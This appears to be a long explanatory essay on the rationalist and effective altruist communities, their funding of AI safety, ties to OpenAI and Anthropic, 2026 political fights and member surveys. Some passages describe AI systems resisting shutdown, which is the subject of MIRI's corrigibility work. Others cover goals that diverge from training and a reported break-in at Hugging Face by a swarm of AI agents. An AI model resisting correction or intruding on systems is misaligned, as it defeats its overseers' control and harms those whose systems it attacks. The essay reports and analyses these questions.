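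Members reply that refusing to name a number doesn't avoid the problem, because a government that lets companies build superintelligence is acting as though the risk is low, even if no official has estimated it. They add that people with different priors should move closer together as they share more evidence. This works well for diseases and elections, where there are always new cases to learn from. Nobody would be left to learn from human extinction, so forecasters have to test themselves on nearer events, such as how fast AI improves.

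In January 2017, Yudkowsky bet Caplan (2017), another economist, that AI would end the world before 1 January 2030. Caplan paid him $100 up front, because Yudkowsky couldn't collect if the world had ended, and Yudkowsky must pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if he loses. The bet is weak evidence of how strongly Yudkowsky believed in an early end, since the terms amount to a loan at about 5.5% a year above inflation, which some borrowers would accept without fearing AI. But if the world hasn't ended by that date, the rule he took from the witch trials requires him to lower his estimate as well as pay Caplan.

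## Effective altruism, the AI companies and politics

Yudkowsky's circle made its case about AI for years before it had much money. Most of the money eventually came from the effective altruism movement, whose founders had set out to pay for things like malaria nets.

### From bed nets to superintelligence

By 2009 effective altruism had Singer's argument about distance, GiveWell's research on charities and the pledges of Giving What We Can. *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) describes the idea as treating charity and ethics "like a math problem".

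In theory, it takes only a few steps to get from Singer's argument to concern about AI. Someone who agrees with him that distance does not weaken a child's claim to help may come to think the same of a child living in 2150, and so come to support longtermism and the prevention of extinction. Effective altruists also favour neglected problems, since the first million dollars spent on a problem usually does more good than the hundredth, and in 2010 almost nobody was paying for research on dangerous AI.

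In practice the shift took years, because GiveWell's co-founder Holden Karnofsky took the problem seriously well before he trusted the people working on it. He wrote on GiveWell's blog in 2010 that AI carried "enormous risks and upsides" and that it was a shame so many people laughed the subject off. He did not think the Singularity Institute, as MIRI was then called, was a good place to send money, but he planned to attend its summit that year and encouraged interested readers to go too.

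The next year Karnofsky debated the matter with Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who had helped to create Skype and supported the institute. In the transcript from GiveWell (2011), Tallinn hoped for practical inventions such as "tripwires", hidden mechanisms that would shut a machine down if it behaved unexpectedly. He admitted that nobody could assess the value of such tools while the machines they were meant for were still an unknown number of years away. Karnofsky replied that this was exactly his problem.

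### Karnofsky's review of the Singularity Institute

In May 2012 Karnofsky posted *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* on Less Wrong, where the institute's supporters would see it. He accepted that reducing existential risk was a promising area for philanthropy, but he thought the institute's arguments were so weak that people who acted on them would make an AI disaster more likely (Karnofsky, 2012).

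Karnofsky asked readers to suppose that the institute designed a Friendly AI, and that a hundred of the world's most intelligent and relevantly experienced people had checked the proof of its friendliness. He still put the chance of catastrophe above 90% if anyone switched the machine on. The proof might contain a mistake, the programmers might have chosen values with terrible unforeseen consequences, or the machine might misunderstand the world. He quoted a Less Wrong member's comparison with cryptography, where researchers prove a system secure and later discover that the proof, or the definition of security, was wrong. Karnofsky's underlying intuition was that complex plans usually fail when nobody can test them along the way.

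He also thought the institute had overlooked a safer design. Google Maps scores possible routes and displays the best one, and the driver decides whether to follow it. In general, a program can

1. calculate which action would best achieve some result, given the data it has, and then
2. either show the answer to a person or carry the action out.

Karnofsky distinguished between a tool, which shows its user an answer, and an agent, which carries it out. He saw no reason to expect a tool to deceive its user, since it isn't trying to achieve anything. He thought a very intelligent tool could help researchers work out how to build a safe agent. Nearly all the software he knew of could run as a tool, and he complained that the institute assumed advanced AI would be an agent.

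Someone had already suggested to Karnofsky that people would build agents anyway, to gain power and outrun their rivals. He answered that such people would be too reckless to use a theory of friendliness even if one existed, so security measures would be needed to stop them. This part of the exchange has held up best. Companies did turn their systems into agents, and in July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Karnofsky was right that engineers could leave out the second step, but that did not mean they would. He was more pessimistic about friendliness in 2012 than the institute was, and its leaders later moved much closer to his view.

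The review also bears on Pascal's mugging. Donors often told Karnofsky that even an "infinitesimal chance" of the institute being right would justify supporting it. He rejected this argument and noted that the institute's leading figures seemed to reject it too. But Karnofsky (2016) later recalled that most of the MIRI supporters he met had relied mainly on it. Yudkowsky can therefore fairly deny that his case depends on tiny probabilities, though a good deal of his early support may have depended on them.

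Luke Muehlhauser, the institute's director, read a draft and agreed that Karnofsky's complaints were either correct or ones the institute had never clearly answered in writing, and he promised reforms. Karnofsky counted this in the institute's favour, but he still thought its mission would gain more if donors withheld their money.

### The money

By then a much larger funder was developing, a foundation that Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna, had launched in 2011 as GiveWell Labs. It later became Open Philanthropy, with Karnofsky as executive director, and is now called Coefficient Giving. The couple's fortune has supplied most of the $7 billion it has given away, according to *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026).

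The foundation was slow to warm to MIRI. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute general support 2017* recalls an earlier grant of $500,000, which the staff had recommended "despite strong reservations". They were not convinced that MIRI's approach to safety was better than others, and they found the quality of its technical work hard to judge. These are some of the foundation's AI grants, from its own pages:

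| Year | Recipient | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | MIRI | $500,000 |
| 2017 | OpenAI | $30 million over three years |
| 2017 | MIRI | $3.75 million over three years |
| 2026 | Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress | $68 million over three years |
| 2026 | Redwood Research, a safety laboratory | more than $70 million over two years |
| 2026 | Resolution, a new alignment organization | $160 million |

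The yearly totals have risen as steeply. According to Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), the foundation committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and the training of new people in 2024, and $351 million in 2025. It expects to pass $1 billion in 2026, having committed $352 million in August alone. The post's author, who leads this work, says the foundation is hurrying because AI able to transform the world may arrive within a few years.

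Alexander Berger, the foundation's chief executive, gave Smith a blunter account of how the interest began about ten years ago. He recalled the staff saying, "It's a low probability, but a really big outcome, and that justifies this attention." That sounds close to the reasoning Karnofsky had refused to accept from the institute's donors, though how close depends on what Berger meant by "low". A 5% risk of catastrophe is low, but it is far higher than the chance that a mugger's story is true. Berger now thinks the early bets look prescient.

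Zachary Robinson, who heads the Centre for Effective Altruism, objects that people mistake his movement for an AI campaign. He told news agency AFP that global health has received "much more money than AI" for many years (*Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story*, Khaleej Times, 2026). The figures for 2025 are consistent with that. *2025 Letter from the CEO* (Berger, 2026) reports that Coefficient Giving directed over $1 billion in total that year. Roughly a third of that went to its AI safety work. GiveWell, which pays mainly for health programmes, made another $418 million in grants.

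In 2026 the balance is shifting toward AI safety, which has quickly caught up with global health. Smith reports that Coefficient Giving is on track to give away $2 billion, about half of which would go to AI safety. Global health funding is growing too. GiveWell expects its own grants to approach or exceed $1 billion this year, with Coefficient Giving's help, according to *Scaling Our Impact, With Support From a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026).

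### DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic

All three companies have links to one or both movements, of quite different kinds.

DeepMind, which was trying to build the kind of AI that Yudkowsky feared, found one of its first investors through the rationalists. Two of its founders, Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, spoke in 2010 at the Singularity Summit, which Yudkowsky's institute ran to promote its ideas. Through the summit they met Peter Thiel, who became an early investor. Tallinn also invested.

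OpenAI was linked to effective altruism through Open Philanthropy. In *OpenAI general support* (2017), the foundation's staff explain that they made the grant more to gain influence than to fund research. Karnofsky would join OpenAI's board, help oversee its safety work and visit about once a week. The staff reasoned that if world-changing AI came within twenty years, OpenAI would matter far more than any group that only studied the risks. They also disclosed that OpenAI researchers Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano advised the foundation and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela.

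The grant was eight times what MIRI got from Open Philanthropy that year, and Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, reckoned that it exceeded all the foundation's other AI safety grants combined. He suspected that the two sides were trading approval, with OpenAI gaining a reputation for safety and the foundation gaining a say in OpenAI's decisions. A commenter on *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat?*, a later EA Forum discussion, thinks critics misunderstand the deal, because OpenAI would have existed without the money and Karnofsky used his seat to get its leaders to spend time on safety. The commenter concedes that it is hard to establish what a single board member changed. Open Philanthropy had promised to check whether the partnership made a concrete difference to what OpenAI did, which is still the right way to judge the grant.

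In 2021 the Amodeis and five colleagues left OpenAI and founded Anthropic. They wanted "a safety-first company from the ground up", according to Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn’t destroy humanity*. Early investors included Tallinn, Moskovitz and Sam Bankman-Fried. Daniela Amodei, now Anthropic's president, is married to Karnofsky, who works there.

Anthropic's leaders nevertheless reject the effective altruist label. Curi and Caputo (2026) collect their denials in *Trump allies open new front against Anthropic CEO over AI "doomerism"*. Daniela Amodei told Wired in 2025, "I don't identify with that terminology." Amanda Askell, a philosopher who joined the company early, says effective altruism is "not a theme of the organization". Dario Amodei, the chief executive, has insisted that he is not a member. But Scribner (2026), in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new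 AI bogeyman*, cites Time's finding of deep ties to the movement among Anthropic's early staff and funders.

Effective altruism has no membership roll, so a person can have friends in the movement, share its funders and many of its worries, and still sincerely decline the name. The denials are good evidence of how these people describe themselves now, but the marriage, the investments and Dario Amodei's years as an adviser to Open Philanthropy are still connections to the movement.

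### What FTX cost

Effective altruism's reputation suffered after Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, collapsed in November 2022. He had been the movement's most famous donor, and he took expected-value reasoning to extremes. In March 2022 he told Tyler Cowen that he would accept a 51% chance of doubling the world against a 49% chance of destroying it, and that he would keep taking the bet. Each bet raises the expected value by 2%, so ten bets raise it by about 22%, but the chance that the world survives all ten is 0.51^10, or about one in 840.

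That arithmetic shows why rich people who plan to give their money away, and so value each extra billion as much as the last, will take gambles that other rich people would refuse. It did not require him to spend his customers' deposits.

The staff of FTX's Future Fund resigned within days. Bankman-Fried had used the fund to support AI safety and other longtermist projects, and many researchers lost money they had been counting on. AFP reports that the movement had grown steadily until then and went through several difficult years afterwards. Berger told Smith that the label now has "a lot of baggage". For AI safety, the damage to reputation has probably lasted longer than the damage to budgets, since Moskovitz and Tuna's money was still available and their foundation has increased its spending several times over.

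### MIRI turns to the public

MIRI focused on mathematics in the years around 2013. In Open Philanthropy's *Conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), Yudkowsky says he will next write up a list of open problems in Friendly AI as fast as he can. His colleagues were running workshops for mathematicians, and Christiano was developing an idea from one workshop about how a formal system might assign probabilities to statements about mathematical truth, including its own. They connected this to AI because a program that rewrites itself needs some grounds for trusting its successor's reasoning.

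One of MIRI's research problems follows from the instrumental convergence thesis, which implies that a machine with almost any goal has a reason to resist being switched off. In 2015 Soares, Yudkowsky and two colleagues asked how to design a machine that would let its makers correct it or shut it down, a property they called corrigibility. A machine that gets too little reward for being shut down will resist, while one that gets too much will try to get itself shut down. They tried to balance the two, but none of their proposals did everything they wanted.

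AI companies made rapid progress by training huge neural networks, and MIRI's proofs gave them little practical help. In 2023 MIRI's leaders made policy and public argument their priorities, and in January 2024 they said they wanted an international agreement to halt progress toward machines smarter than people.

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* presents Yudkowsky and Soares's case to general readers. They argue from evolution that training a mind to behave in a certain way does not give it the goal its trainers intended. Natural selection favoured human ancestors who liked sweet food, because sugar supplied energy, but their descendants invented sucralose, which tastes sweet and supplies almost no energy. Similarly, a machine that learned to be helpful in training might turn out to have a goal that matched helpfulness only while it had few options.

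A sceptic can answer that engineers, unlike evolution, have foresight and can test a model, look inside it and retrain it. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that this works only while people can survive the failures, and that they would not survive the first failure of a superintelligence. Much then depends on whether lessons from weaker systems carry over to stronger ones, which nobody can test safely.

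MIRI proposes a drastic agreement under which the United States and China would work together to gather AI chips in declared facilities, monitor their use and restrict some kinds of research. Dossier's *AI Doomers Agree on One Thing*, a hostile commentary, calls this "complete tyranny". That is an exaggeration, but any treaty strict enough to work would give some authority great power over computing, and MIRI's supporters have to argue that the danger justifies that power.

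### September 2026

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old British researcher, announced that he was leaving Anthropic and the AI industry. He had spent three years, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, working on pretraining, the stage at which a model is trained on vast amounts of text. He wrote that the companies were "gambling with our lives". Stanciuc (2026) points out in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Coxon called the companies' safety work inadequate to the pressure they were under, but did not call it fake. He argued that researchers could see the danger but carried on because they expected a competitor to go faster if they stopped.

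Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, responded to the resignation the next day, writing that Coxon was right. He put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%, and added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence. In its official response, reported in City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*, the company said it had some of the strongest safeguards in the industry and had always been open about the risks.

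Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic*, a profile from The Wall Street Journal, traces Coxon's worry to Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, which he came across at school in Oxford. After studying mathematics at Cambridge, he joined a London circle of rationalists who hoped to remake British government and had a foothold in politics through Dominic Cummings, then an adviser in Downing Street. He lived at Newspeak House, a residential college where young people argued about technology and politics. He says he relates to rationalists but opposes some practices associated with them, such as polyamory and veganism.

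None of this made Coxon an activist. When he was at OpenAI, a friend tried to talk him out of working on pretraining because it might be dangerous, but he stayed. He moved to Anthropic in May because he thought it was more transparent. After the Hugging Face attack he considered switching to safety work, but, according to Mint's *Who is Jacob Coxon?*, he decided that even this "felt like being complicit in the race".

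The News International's *Anthropic insider's viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) reports that his post brought three senators from opposite ends of the AI debate together behind one bill. Within the week, rival laboratory heads Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk had all publicly called for AI development to slow down, and Dario Amodei said that he agreed with Coxon more than he disagreed.

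President Trump told Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, that "the whole thing is a hoax". The Defense Department posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism". Its under secretary Emil Michael said on Fox News that the push for AI safety came from a "pretty dystopian" ideology. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, blamed a "Doomer Industrial Complex" of organizations with ties to effective altruism.

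The administration had older grievances. In October 2025 Sacks had accused Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, of using fear to win regulations that would suit the company. Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, judged that Clark and Amodei were sincere. Anthropic was also fighting the government in court over limits it had placed on the military's use of its models. When Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, accused effective altruists of trying to "strong arm the United States military into submission", he probably had that dispute in mind at least as much as Peter Singer's ideas.

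On 24 September Curi and Caputo revealed a memo circulating in the White House, written by a political adviser to Trump who does not work there. The adviser portrayed effective altruism as a cultish fringe that had "built the AI-doom pipeline" and preferred "shrimp over families", a reference to some members' concern for the welfare of farmed shrimp. The adviser named Amodei as one of the people who built the network and labelled his family ties "The Anthropic knot". The adviser also mentioned Bankman-Fried and listed abortion, veganism and civil rights for "digital minds", without directly connecting Amodei to any of these.

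The campaign does not seem to have calmed the public. Forlini cites a Politico poll in which 63% of Americans thought AI posed at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity, and she reports that hostility to AI has grown since the attacks began.

### October and November

On 5 October Coxon testified to New York City Council, which was considering protections for whistleblowers and a city-run "kill switch". According to The Business Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon testifies at New York City Council AI hearing*, he thought a kill switch might help for a while but wanted development of the most advanced models to slow down. Logan Graham, who had gone to parties on the roof of Newspeak House in the same years as Coxon, appeared for Anthropic.

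The council's speaker, Julie Menin, asked the companies how likely the worst case was. Morgan Dwyer of OpenAI said she didn't know, and that it didn't matter whether the chance was 1%, 10% or 20%, because none of these was "remotely acceptable". Dugan reports in *NYC Lawmakers Grill AI Executives and Former Employees as City Weighs Guardrails* that Menin also confronted the panel with Altman's remark, published the day before, that the world should accept "some bad things happening" in return for the technology's benefits.

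Effective altruists were meanwhile regaining confidence. Robinson told AFP that "we're on an up right now" and pointed to attendance at the movement's New York conference in October. He blamed some of the hostility on ideas that are "just strange enough" for people to misunderstand.

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November, in an offering that valued the company at about $1.5 trillion. Attacks from the right continued, and Wilcox (2026), in *Claude’s cultish creators see AI doom*, accused the company of wrapping its commercial ambitions in a "bizarre, left-wing ideology". The offering also gives Anthropic's staff fortunes to donate, and Smith expects Coefficient Giving to be one of the two main channels for the new wealth from AI. Berger insists of his foundation that "we're definitely not the Anthropic Foundation". Concern about its closeness to Anthropic is still reasonable, because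 it supports Redwood Research and other groups that help to check the AI companies' work.

### Who built the "pipeline"

The memo's claim is wrong about where the fear of AI came from. Alan Turing suggested in 1951 that machines might eventually take control, and in 1960 the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that we had better be sure a machine's purpose is the one we really want. Neither belonged to anything resembling this movement. Yudkowsky's institute was six or seven years old when GiveWell opened, and five years later Karnofsky was still advising donors not to fund it.

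The economics writer Noah Smith draws a similar conclusion on his blog, Noahpinion. He thinks the White House has picked the wrong target, because the people it has in mind are the rationalists, whose ideas go back to the Extropians. In his view, effective altruists joined after the basic ideas were in place and have had much less influence on the subject than people suppose.

He is right about the order of events, but he probably underrates how much the money mattered. Berger, speaking as the main donor, told Ben Smith that the organizations now studying AI safety "clearly would not exist without philanthropic support". Coefficient Giving also supports courses and career advice that bring newcomers into the field. If "pipeline" means a path from worried student to paid job in AI safety, effective altruists built most of it, and some are proud of it. Nadav Brandes, a geneticist at the New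 York conference, told AFP that without these pioneers nobody would take the issue seriously even now.

Wilcox adds that Moskovitz's philanthropy helps to fund a centre that places journalists who cover AI in major newsrooms, and that a communications firm sought interviews for Coxon. Readers deserve to know about these ties. Coxon says that he made his decision alone and asked members of the AI safety community for advice afterwards. They did help to spread his message, but publicity doesn't explain why Hubinger agreed with him, and the break-in at Hugging Face did happen.

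Much of the alarm also comes from people outside the movement. Geoffrey Hinton, who did much to invent modern neural networks, had already warned about AI. In November, the computer scientist and Turing Award winner Judea Pearl and two Nobel laureates, the economist Oliver Hart and the physicist Sheldon Glashow, signed a public protest against Anthropic. The movement's influence, however limited, has also led people to build AI as well as to warn about it. Coxon read Bostrom, worried about superintelligence, and then spent three years helping to build more powerful models.

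### Inside the labs or against them

The protest they signed shows a division that is missing from the White House memo. The nonprofit Center for AI Safety published it as the "MisAnthropic" statement the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. At least 80 prominent researchers, executives and academics signed, according to The National's *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (2026). They objected that Anthropic warns that self-improving AI could escape human control "yet races to build it first". Nate Soares of MIRI was among them. Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?* reports that some other signatories want AI to advance faster, which suggests that resentment of Anthropic has more than one source.

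The signatories objected to Anthropic's decision in February to drop its commitment to pause development unilaterally if adequate safety measures were not in place. They also objected to its filing for investors, in which it described a "virtuous cycle" where each version of its Claude models helps to build the next, and presented this as a competitive advantage. I. J. Good described this feedback loop in 1965, and Yudkowsky has feared it since 2002.

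People who work at the AI companies make a serious argument that if someone is going to build these machines anyway, it is better that the leaders include people who worry about them, and that those people need advanced models to study. Their opponents answer that every careful company adds to the competition. Invented figures can illustrate the disagreement. Suppose there is a 50% chance that superintelligence arrives before anyone knows how to control it, and a 20% chance that such an early arrival leads to disaster. The total risk is 10%. If a careful company joins and cuts the 20% to 15%, but the extra competition raises the chance of an early arrival to 70%, the total risk becomes 0.7 × 0.15, or 10.5%, which is slightly worse. If the chance of an early arrival rose only to 60%, the total would be 9%, and the company would have helped. Nobody has measured either effect, so people who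 agree about the danger can still disagree about whether to work at these companies.

In *Anthropic delenda est*, Holly Elmore, who runs the protest group PauseAI US, calls Anthropic perhaps the "most insidious" AI company because it has popularized the idea that superintelligence can be safe as long as the right people build it. She wants development to stop until there is scientific agreement on safety and the public has consented. In an interview with the podcaster Liron Shapira, she describes lobbying Congress four days after Coxon's post and finding offices suddenly eager for details. Shapira, a volunteer for her group, recalls that congressional staff who had flatly refused to discuss a treaty were asking a few weeks later how much to spend on a government safety institute. Both are campaigners with a reason to see progress, though the senators' change of heart is consistent with their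 accounts.

Elmore has also fallen out with Yudkowsky, though he demands much the same thing in his book as she does on her placards. MIRI once hoped to build an AI itself and use it for a "pivotal act", a single step that would prevent anyone else from building a dangerous one. Elmore sees this as a plan for a coup, and complains that Yudkowsky has never asked himself whether he had the right to attempt it. Shapira thinks Yudkowsky took enough account of everyone's consent when he proposed in 2004 that a superintelligence should do what humanity would want if people knew more and thought more clearly. He also thinks Yudkowsky would have involved more people as the work advanced. Elmore replied that there was plenty of evidence he would not have.

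## Who belongs to these communities

Neither rationalists nor effective altruists keep a list of members. Most figures on who they are come from surveys that members run on one another, which include only people who care enough to fill in a long questionnaire.

### The people who answer

Scott Alexander ran the first Less Wrong survey in 2009. Of the 166 people who answered, 160 were men and five were women, according to his *Survey Results* (2009). The survey was largest in 2016, with 3,083 respondents. A volunteer who posts as Screwtape runs it now. The latest survey with published results opened in December 2024 and drew only 279 respondents. LessWrong's index, *Surveys*, lists another for 2025 but no results from it.

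Screwtape recruits survey respondents mainly on LessWrong. In 2023, 76% of respondents had found the link there and 17% on the chat service Discord. Recruiting there favours the site's most active users. In 2024, 27% of respondents had written a post that reached the front page, and Screwtape refused to believe that so many users in general had done so.

Alexander's own blog reaches far more people. *ACX Survey Results 2025* (Astral Codex Ten, 2025) reports 5,975 responses to the survey he ran around the start of 2025. Every subscriber gets an email about the survey, so respondents probably include many readers who enjoy the essays but have never thought of joining a community.

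Rethink Priorities, a research organization within effective altruism, received 2,078 responses to its EA Survey in 2024. Its researchers suspect that less committed people are less likely to take part. They say they can't check how representative the sample is, because nobody knows the movement's true make-up.

| | Less Wrong, 2009 | Less Wrong, 2024 | EA Survey, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 166 | 279 | 2,078 |
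| Average age | 27 | 32 | 32 |
| Women | 3% | 12% | 26% |
| Not white | 6% | 18% | 25% |

Women made up 12% of the 2024 Less Wrong sample, and 14 of those 32 women were trans. By sex assigned at birth, 92% of respondents were male. The Extropians were mostly men too, so the imbalance is older than Less Wrong.

The average age on Less Wrong stayed at 27 from 2009 to 2014 and was 28 in 2016. Screwtape concluded in *2022 Survey Results* (2023) that people probably find the site, grow out of it and are replaced by younger people. Between 2016 and 2024, however, the average rose by four years. It would have risen by eight if nobody had joined or left, so the site is still gaining new people, but either too few to keep the average from rising or older ones than before. Effective altruists do now join later, at about 28 on average, compared with 25 in the movement's early years.

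About 70% of respondents to the 2024 Less Wrong survey had at least a bachelor's degree. About 58% worked or studied in computing, including 15% in AI, and half lived in the United States. Readers of Alexander's blog, Astral Codex Ten, are more concentrated in English-speaking countries. A reader who commented on the blog counted almost 75% of its 2025 survey respondents in the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand and Ireland.

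Among the Less Wrong respondents, 36% chose liberal as their political label, 28% libertarian, 18% social democrat and 5% conservative. Libertarians and anarchists together are about half as common on Less Wrong as they were among the Extropians. Effective altruists are further left, with 70% on the left or centre-left, 7% libertarian and under 5% on the right. Nearly half of effective altruists are vegan or vegetarian.

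The share of effective altruists who place themselves on the left, rather than the centre-left, fell between 2022 and 2024. At least some of the shift came from people changing their politics, or at least their label. Among leftists who answered both surveys, 27% had moved to the centre-left. One reader of the results guessed that leftists had quit over the movement's scandals. About three-quarters of the 2022 respondents did not answer the 2024 survey, but leftists were hardly more likely to drop out than centrists.

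### God, freezers and catastrophe

In 2024, 78% of Less Wrong survey respondents were atheists, 11% were agnostics and 9% were theists. But some 63% came from families that believed in God, if only in a lukewarm way. About 72% named a form of Christianity as the last religion their families had practised, and 9% named Judaism. The EA Survey left out religion that year to save space.

More people talk about cryonics than sign up for it. Of the 262 people who answered the question, 13 (5%) had signed up or were finishing the paperwork, while 30% did not want to sign up. The median respondent put the chance of revival at 10%.

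Experienced members of the community were more likely than newcomers to have signed up for cryonics, even though they thought it less likely to work. Gwern, a pseudonymous essayist, quotes results from the 2013 survey in which newcomers gave a frozen person a 21% chance of revival and experienced members gave 15%. None of the newcomers had signed up, compared with 13% of the experienced members. The community may teach people to act on long odds or make an unusual purchase feel normal, or people inclined to sign up may stay longer.

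The question closest to AI risk in the 2024 results was about the probability of a global catastrophe of any kind, which the survey usually defines as one that kills more than 90% of humanity before 2100. The median answer was 30%. A quarter of respondents said 10% or less, and a quarter said about 65% or more. These estimates also cover pandemics and wars, so respondents' estimates for AI alone can't be higher. Yudkowsky is nearly certain of ruin if the AI race continues, which puts him well outside the middle of opinion on the site he founded. The median date for the Singularity was 2040, but respondents answered before two years of very fast progress and might well choose an earlier date now.

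Comparisons with the public are easy to get wrong. In *The General Social Survey and the ACX Survey* (2025), Screwtape compared Alexander's readers with respondents to a large survey of American adults. The readers were younger and more male, as expected. Screwtape also noticed that the American survey asked about AI taking jobs, while Alexander had asked about existential risk, so the readers' apparently lower worry about AI may not reflect a real difference.

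### Whether membership sharpens judgement

Screwtape also wanted to know whether the community achieves its purpose of making people more rational. The 2023 survey asked for several predictions that later events could settle, such as whether OpenAI would release GPT-5 before the end of 2024. Screwtape graded 80 people with the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

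The average forecasting score was 0.213. The 35 people who had read all or nearly all of the Sequences averaged 0.212, and the 39 who had been around for more than five years averaged 0.202. The best forecaster had read less than a quarter of the Sequences, and the worst had read nearly all of them. Individual scores varied so much that Screwtape did not trust any of these differences. The results give no sign that the training works, though they come from too few questions to show that it fails.

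In 2024 Screwtape tried a version of the accountant-and-jazz test. Half of the respondents estimated the chances of two political events, averaging 36% for one about Trump's tariffs and 23% for one about federal cuts. The other half estimated the chance that both would happen and averaged 26%. Both events together can't be more likely than the cuts alone, but each group had only about a hundred people, so the three-point gap could easily be chance.

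### One label, both or neither

In the 2024 Less Wrong survey, 26% of respondents said they were members of the effective altruism community, 31% answered "sorta" and 43% said no. The overlap is about a quarter, or more than half if "sorta" counts as membership. Many respondents were also unsure whether they belonged to Less Wrong itself. Only 45% called themselves members, and 12% said they were not.

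Readers of Alexander's blog hedge even more. About 13% of survey respondents identified as rationalists and 44% as "sorta" rationalists, while 12% identified as effective altruists and a third as "sorta" effective altruists. The number of rationalists among the respondents is about 700, or about 3,100 if the "sorta" rationalists are included.

These figures give only the share of rationalists who are effective altruists. The share of effective altruists who are rationalists could be very different. If there were 1,000 rationalists, 260 of them effective altruists, and 10,000 effective altruists in all, the overlap would be 26% of rationalists but 2.6% of effective altruists. Screwtape looked for an EA survey with a comparable question about rationalists and couldn't find one.

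Some people accept one label, rationalist or effective altruist, and refuse the other, as Mowshowitz does. Most Less Wrong survey respondents give less to charity than effective altruists urge. Among those who answered the question, the median gift over the past year was $300. Screwtape also expects some readers to refuse the rationalist label, and addresses those thinking "eh, I'm not really a rationalist" in the invitation to the *2025 Unofficial LessWrong Census/Survey* (2025).

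### Houses, a campus and meetups

The community's in-person life happens largely in and around Berkeley, where many members share houses and some have several partners. Journalists tend to describe this life because it is the most visible, but it is not typical of survey respondents. In 2024, 19% of Less Wrong respondents lived with roommates and 40% with a partner or spouse. Some 55% preferred monogamy and 20% polyamory. About one in eight had found a job or an employee through the community, and 9% had dated someone they met there. More than a fifth had been to a Secular Solstice, a midwinter ceremony without a god.

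The main gathering place is Lighthaven, a converted Berkeley hotel. Transformer's *Plz Don't Kill Us* describes it as the rationalists' default conference centre and clubhouse, and says women are usually scarce there. In July 2026 two organizers, the writer Aella and Ronny Fernandez, tried to bring in a different crowd. Nearly 60 online video makers lived at Lighthaven rent-free for a month, on condition that they posted a video every day. MIRI paid part of the cost, hoping some would become better messengers about AI than people in its own circle.

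The idea came partly from CJ the X, a video essayist who had told a MIRI retreat that "everyone hates you guys". CJ also complained to Transformer that the people warning about AI use it more than anyone else they know. Fernandez and his colleagues kept telling the guests they didn't have to mention AI, because Fernandez thought such a programme would turn into an "indoctrination camp" unless the hosts worked hard to prevent it. One guest, Tyler Alterman, had spent the 2010s as a professional effective altruist and said he had turned himself into a "cause robot".

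Elsewhere, people mostly meet in pubs, parks and libraries. Screwtape, who also goes by Skyler, organizes meetups for Alexander's readers and announced them in more than 180 cities for autumn 2026, including Abuja, Brisbane, Doha and Zagreb. Newcomers in Doha were to look for a teenager in a green T-shirt on the mezzanine of the national library. The Brisbane meetup was also for local effective altruists and people interested in AI safety. Screwtape invited anyone who read the announcement, including people who had never agreed with Alexander. By early 2025, only a quarter of the readers surveyed had been to one of these meetups, and 4% went regularly.

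### What outside observers noticed

This description draws less on social scientists than on members and journalists. Hughes is a sociologist, but he was writing about his own movement. Gideon Lewis-Kraus wrote in The New Yorker that rationalists pride themselves on holding orderly debates about objectionable ideas, often with objectionable people. In The New Atlantis, Tara Isabella Burton, who writes about religion, described an optimism she considers typical of Silicon Valley, the belief that clever people with the right mental tools can save the world by thinking better.

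The resemblance to Silicon Valley has limits. Noah Smith, who has lived on and off in the Bay Area for 25 years, recalls on Noahpinion that in the 2000s San Francisco's programmers looked to the Electronic Frontier Foundation, which campaigns for freedom online, rather than to Less Wrong. Observers like Smith can reliably describe how people talk in their social circles, but not how many readers in Ohio or Poland think the same way.

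### Disputed borders

Some people who have rationalist friends and read the same writers call themselves "rationalist-adjacent", which lets them take part without having to defend everything Yudkowsky says. Others call themselves post-rationalists, or TPOT, short for "this part of Twitter". Many of them used to belong to the community but came to find it dogmatic or cultish, and too little interested in the parts of life that can't be measured. Only 3% of respondents to a Less Wrong survey in 2024 identified as post-rationalists, but the survey is a poor way to count them because it was run on the site they left. The Zizians, a violent splinter group, are even harder to classify, because they came out of the Bay Area community and turned against its leading organizations.

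Membership doesn't depend on working on AI safety either. In the 2024 survey, 47% of respondents said they did not belong to the AI alignment community. And a researcher can come to worry about AI because of something a model did at work, without having read any of the Sequences.

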